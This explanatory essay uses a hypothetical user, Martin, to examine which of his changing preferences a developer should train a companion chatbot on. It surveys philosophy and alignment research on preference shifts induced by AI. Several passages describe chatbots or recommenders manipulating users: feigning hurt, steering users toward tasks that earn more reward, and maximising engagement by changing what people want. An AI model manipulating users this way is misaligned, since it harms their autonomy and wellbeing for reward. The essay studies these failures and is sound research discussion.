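Suppose Martin starts using a companion chatbot in January, when he likes to see friends about four evenings a week. By September he says that one evening is plenty, and he rates the chatbot highly. One Friday he tells it that he doesn't feel like going to a friend's dinner. The chatbot could offer to keep him company while he watches a film at home, or encourage him to go and offer to talk afterwards. The developer wants to train the next version on Martin's preferences and has to decide which ones to use.

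In January, Martin would have scored the staying-in reply 3 out of 10 and the going-out reply 8. In September, he would score them 9 and 5. Suppose he was sincere both times and would have given the same scores the next day. The developer then can't use consistency tests to choose between the January and September scores.

### His preferences now

Training on the September scores favours the staying-in reply. The argument for using those scores is that Martin's evenings are his own business, and a developer who overrides him treats him as unable to run his life. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, calls the political version of this view subjective welfarism, which treats all existing preferences as equal. She grants that it starts from respect for persons, but objects that respecting people is not the same as respecting their preferences.

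Her examples come from India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work. She didn't protest, because she thought things could not be otherwise. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, severely malnourished women without reliable clean water did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme reached them. If policy simply followed existing preferences, there would have been no reason to help any of these women.

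Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have fitted them to their circumstances. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of justice when the process that shaped those wants may have settled the choice in advance. The preface to the 2016 edition considers the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit. Any action would then satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying preferences would give us no basis for choosing what to do. A developer would have the same problem with a chatbot that could lead a user to like any reply.

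But Martin may not resemble the fox. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster meant an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. That fits Martin if he struggled to keep friends and then decided company was overrated, but not if his friends still invite him and he has found he likes quiet evenings. The scores would be 9 and 5 in both cases.

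A defender of preferences can also argue that the women in Nussbaum's example from Andhra Pradesh may have lacked only information about what was possible, and would always have chosen clean water if they had known they could have it. The remedy would then be to inform people and keep respecting their choices. This helps the developer only if there is something Martin doesn't know.

### His preferences before

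The going-out reply has the higher January score, and using the January scores removes the model's reward for changing Martin. But people often give up aims, and it isn't obvious that they should still be held to the ones they've given up.

Derek Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. My desire to swim this evening is conditional, because I want to swim only if I still feel like it then. To illustrate the other kind, Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He signs a document giving it away and makes his wife promise not to let him revoke it if his ideals fade. If Martin went to dinners in January because he enjoyed them, his desire to go lapsed when the enjoyment did. If he went because he wanted to be someone his friends could rely on, that desire may still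 count. A developer could find out by asking him in January whether he would want to keep going even if he stopped enjoying the dinners.

The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a different difficulty. Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. In January, Martin had never had a companion that was awake at three in the morning, so he was partly guessing when he scored life with one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on Paul to argue that an assistant anchored to someone's existing values may prevent experiences that would change those values.

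They built a mathematical model of this anchoring. Each user has values, an assistant that keeps a running estimate of them, and a social environment in which the most useful values drift over time. At every step, the user's values move a fraction w of the way towards the environment and a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate. The estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user. If the environment drifts at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind it by

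lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With the default values of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40v, twice what it would be without the assistant. Raising α to 0.4 increases it to 100v. Raising λ to 0.4 as well brings it back to 40v, because the assistant now keeps up with the user. In simulations with 1,000 users, stronger influence also slowed recovery from sudden changes in the environment.

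Tomašev and colleagues did not test any of this on people, and their assumptions produce much of the result. They call α "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures how hard the assistant pulls users towards its record of their past. The model also assumes that users should match their environment. They acknowledge that it cannot distinguish useful adaptation from harmful drift, such as the erosion of human rights protections, which anchoring might resist. If everyone around Martin were giving up friends for chatbots, the model would rate him as better adapted the faster he did the same.

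Their remedy, an assistant that updates quickly, is little help to Martin either. It would stop holding him to his January preferences, but it would adopt the September ones that the chatbot helped produce.

### Combining earlier and later selves

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* proposes a compromise. As Tomašev and colleagues describe it, a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of past, present and anticipated future selves. Suppose that whichever advice Martin follows, he will be content with the resulting life a year later:

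| Martin's score | Staying-in reply | Going-out reply |
|---|---|---|
| In January | 3 | 8 |
| In September | 9 | 5 |
| A year later, having followed the advice | 10 | 10 |
| Total with equal weights | 22 | 23 |

The future selves' scores cancel out, and the going-out reply wins by one point. If September is weighted more than 1.25 times as heavily as January, the staying-in reply wins.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that nobody knows how to set such weights, and that splitting a person into moments ignores the practical unity that makes him one person. The totals also assume that a rating of 9 in September means as much as a 9 in January. In Pettigrew's defence, a developer who trains on current ratings has also chosen weights, by putting all the weight on September. That developer has probably never had to justify the choice.

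### What he would want if he knew more

Some of Martin's September scores may be based on false beliefs. He may think that his friends invite him only to be polite, or that the chatbot misses him when he is away. A developer could try to infer what he would want without these false beliefs, or after thinking harder about his life.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It works when preferences change because people learn something. When values change, a fully informed January Martin and September Martin may still disagree, and neither has made a mistake that the other could correct. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that somebody has to decide what counts as full information. Statistics on loneliness and health might move Martin one way, and an account of how dull last year's dinners were the other.

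*Constructive Alignment* proposes a more modest version, which avoids much of this by requiring only that a system not increase errors in the factual beliefs on which people's preferences depend. The requirement does not cover moral disagreements. The developer could penalise replies implying that the chatbot gets lonely, without taking a view on how many evenings Martin should spend with friends.

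Experience may not be a better guide than hypothetical knowledge, because anyone who has been thoroughly won over to a new way of living would choose not to go back. Nussbaum reports that the women in Andhra Pradesh, who had lived both with and without the improvements, would not go back. Martin has also lived both ways, and he wouldn't go back either.

Nussbaum begins with an independent argument for a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, and treats people's considered desires as additional support. The list includes affiliation with other people. Critics accuse feminists who argue this way of telling women what is good for them. Nussbaum replies that tradition and intimidation can weaken even the desire for basic liberties, so refusing to criticise existing preferences may serve democracy less well than criticising them. Her goal is also for people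 to have these capabilities, whether or not they choose to use them. Martin may stay at home every night as long as he could still have company if he wanted it. On this view, a good chatbot might help him decline the dinner in a way that gets him invited again.

### What he would want without the chatbot

The developer could instead ask what Martin would want in September if he had never used the chatbot. His tastes might have shifted slightly anyway, to scores of 4 for staying in and 7 for going out.

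Even without the chatbot, other things would have influenced Martin's preferences. He might have spent the year on social media, or been miserable. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that comparison with no intervention is inadequate where people's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. It suggests choosing a comparison that suits the setting, such as a human tutor for an educational system. For a companion chatbot, the equivalent might be a good pen friend, but the developer would then be judging what counts as good influence as well as removing the chatbot's effect.

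The comparison is more useful for detecting large changes in preferences. If Martin scores the staying-in reply 9 but would have scored it 4 without the chatbot's influence, the chatbot has greatly changed what he wants. The developer can investigate why without assuming that 4 is the correct score.

### What he wants to want

People also have preferences about their preferences. Harry Frankfurt's example is the unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If Martin gives a 9 to the reply about staying in but wishes he felt like going out, a developer following Frankfurt would give priority to the wish. *Constructive Alignment* builds on this idea. It separates short-term wants, goals, identity and values, and proposes that systems should not worsen conflicts among them.

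But months of conversation can also change what Martin wishes he wanted. Once he is content to need few friends, his wants and wishes no longer conflict. One can also ask why a desire about a desire deserves more authority than the first, and whether a third is needed to endorse the second. Frankfurt answered that the series stops when a person commits to a desire wholeheartedly. This is a plausible account of what it means to endorse a desire, but a chatbot could help produce that commitment. So although a conflict between Martin's wants and his wishes is good evidence of a problem, the lack of conflict is weak evidence that there is no problem.

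### How the change came about

Another approach is to judge the influence without deciding which preferences are best. One common criterion is whether the influence was covert. If the chatbot acted hurt whenever Martin went out, and he stopped going out without noticing why, he never decided on the change for himself. He did decide for himself if he compared his evenings and concluded that he preferred the quiet ones.

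*Full-Stack Alignment* suggests looking at the reasons for a change. A new value may improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission in it, or by explaining how to balance two values that conflict. Martin might move from "never turn down an invitation" to "be there when friends need me", which keeps what mattered in the old rule. Deciding that people are tiring would not fix anything in that rule. But a chatbot could give him a respectable reason for a change, so the developer would also have to check where the reason came from.

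*Constructive Alignment* tries to turn such criteria into constraints on training. Its bounded-influence constraint compares people's expected preferences under a system with those under a baseline, and limits the total difference and the speed of change. If a developer applied this constraint to the average across users, opposite effects could cancel. A companion chatbot that led half its users to want one more social evening a week and the other half one fewer would appear to have no influence. A separate constraint, reflective endorsement, tests whether people later approve of what happened. Martin might approve because the chatbot had won him over, so the other constraints are still needed to detect manipulation.

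The paper offers an argument and a formal sketch, but no simulation or test on people. It leaves the baselines, measures and limits for others to choose. Its constraints would be hard to enforce until someone shows how to measure the changes they restrict.

Judging the process also has a limit in principle, because it doesn't settle whether the outcome is good for Martin. A chatbot might trick him into avoiding friends who were ruining his health, and an honest conversation might leave him worse off. Nussbaum argues that any acceptable procedure for sorting preferences will contain so many values that it amounts to a view of what is good. Even so, the developer can reject some replies without deciding which version of Martin to follow. Pretending to be hurt, for example, is a bad way to influence him whether he then stays home or goes to dinner.

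### Giving up preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for the right preferences to train on. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters and should not be the target. They point out that RLHF annotators usually judge whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not what they want for their own lives. They propose training each system to meet the standards of its role. For example, a good assistant helps someone understand a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It lets the person's values change through reflection, or even drift, but doesn't manipulate the person.

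Martin's developer would then ask which reply a good companion would give. Martin's ratings would still help the chatbot learn his tastes in films, but they would not define good companionship.

Even with a standard for each role, a chatbot can have an incentive to influence which role the user chooses. Suppose it earns 9 points for an evening's conversation and 6 for helping Martin plan a dinner, and training maximises the total across both. It then gains 3 points whenever it steers him from planning to chatting, even if it does each job well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that rank outcomes within a task but have no preference about which tasks the user sets or when, though they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

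*Full-Stack Alignment* also rejects relying on preferences alone and proposes "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. Such a model could represent Martin's wish for meaningful connection separately from the hours he spends chatting, whereas the two are indistinguishable in engagement figures. The paper describes this work as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

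Somebody must then choose the norms. A company that earns money from use might define a good companion as one that is always available, while a psychologist might define it as one that helps people need it less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards, with different standards for different systems. This still requires elicitation, and models may already have influenced the people taking part. But Martin's friends and people who have given up companion chatbots could help set the standard, whereas they have no say in his ratings. Training on ratings also involves choosing a norm, since it makes the user's approval at the time the measure of a good reply.

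### Protecting the answers

Looking beyond Martin's current ratings requires evidence about how the chatbot affected him. The simplest source is a panel of similar people who have never used it. Their answers show what such people want without the product, but people who avoid chatbots may differ from those who seek them out, and they can only guess what using one is like. With over a billion people using AI, a panel with no exposure would be small and unusual, and its members would still read text written by models and talk to friends who use them. A panel that has avoided one particular companion chatbot is easier to maintain, but it reveals only that product's influence and misses any effects that all chatbots share.

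Randomising who gets a product avoids the bias that arises when people who choose to use it differ from those who don't. Suppose a developer gives the companion chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, all of whom initially want to spend four evenings a week with friends. By September, the companion group wants 2.5 evenings on average and the others want 3.5. The companion has reduced the average by one evening, and it would have fallen by half an evening without the companion. This doesn't show how much of Martin's drop from four evenings to one the chatbot caused, or whether the change was good for anyone.

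Such trials are feasible even with a product that people already use. *Constructive Alignment* describes one in which researchers randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 American elections. Deactivation reduced news consumption and political polarisation and increased reported well-being. These trials take time, require payments to participants and raise ethical concerns about exposing people to a product that may harm them. With a billion users, small effects are easy to detect, but people in the control group may use a rival chatbot or see less of friends who stay at home to use one. Developers can easily randomise which version of a chatbot people receive, for instance one with or without messages inviting users back. This isolates the effect of a feature but does not measure the effects of what both versions share.

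Asking people again after a delay separates passing influence from lasting influence, if they stop using the chatbot in the meantime. If Martin takes a month off and wants three evenings again, his September answer depended on continued use. If he still wants one, the change has lasted, though it may be either a discovery or a harm. Since people's answers vary anyway, the developer also needs a comparison group. It is easy to send a second survey to millions of users but harder to persuade them to give up something they rely on, and those who agree may be the least attached to it.

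A separate elicitor, either a person or a different model, would keep the chatbot from influencing Martin while he rates it and from earning reward by how it asks the question. It could not undo the chatbot's influence over the previous eight months. Human interviewers are too expensive to reach most of a billion users, so the elicitor would usually be a model. If it came from the same company or learned from similar data, it might share the chatbot's biases, and the developer would have to test for that.

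The developer could also show Martin his January and September answers, along with those of people who never had the companion, and ask which of his answers he stands by and how he wants the chatbot to respond. This is the most direct way to find out whether he endorses the change, and it lets him correct a misreading. But the presentation could steer him, and he may defend the way he has been living. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. Automated summaries could make it possible to ask every user, but a mistake in how they present the comparison would then affect all of them.

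No study cited here has tested whether panels, delays, separate elicitors or returned results improve a training objective for a model that has influenced its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests a way to estimate how preferences would change without a recommender, but only in simulation. The method starts with records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. A neural network learns to infer each user's changing preferences from these records, using an assumed rule for how preferences produce choices. The developer can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed. A recommender that shows items at random stands in for having no recommender, and the researchers call the resulting preference changes natural.

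They then trained a recommender to do well by three standards at once: users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences and their estimated natural ones. With Martin's scores, the staying-in reply gets 9 + 3 + 4 = 16 and the going-out reply gets 5 + 8 + 7 = 20, so the method would favour going out. In the simulation, it gave up about 30% of engagement in return for much better scores by the other two standards:

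| What the recommender maximised | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real developer would not have. When Carroll and colleagues used the neural network's estimates instead, the two recommenders still ranked in the correct order. But the engagement-only recommender scored 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, so the estimates understated how badly it served those preferences.

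The researchers also designed the simulation so that a recommender planning far ahead would gain by changing its users, and they caution that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The baseline would need rethinking for a companion chatbot, because random replies would be nonsense. A billion users would supply plenty of data for the network, but nearly all of it would come from people some system had already influenced. A developer would have to check the estimates against a randomised trial before relying on them.
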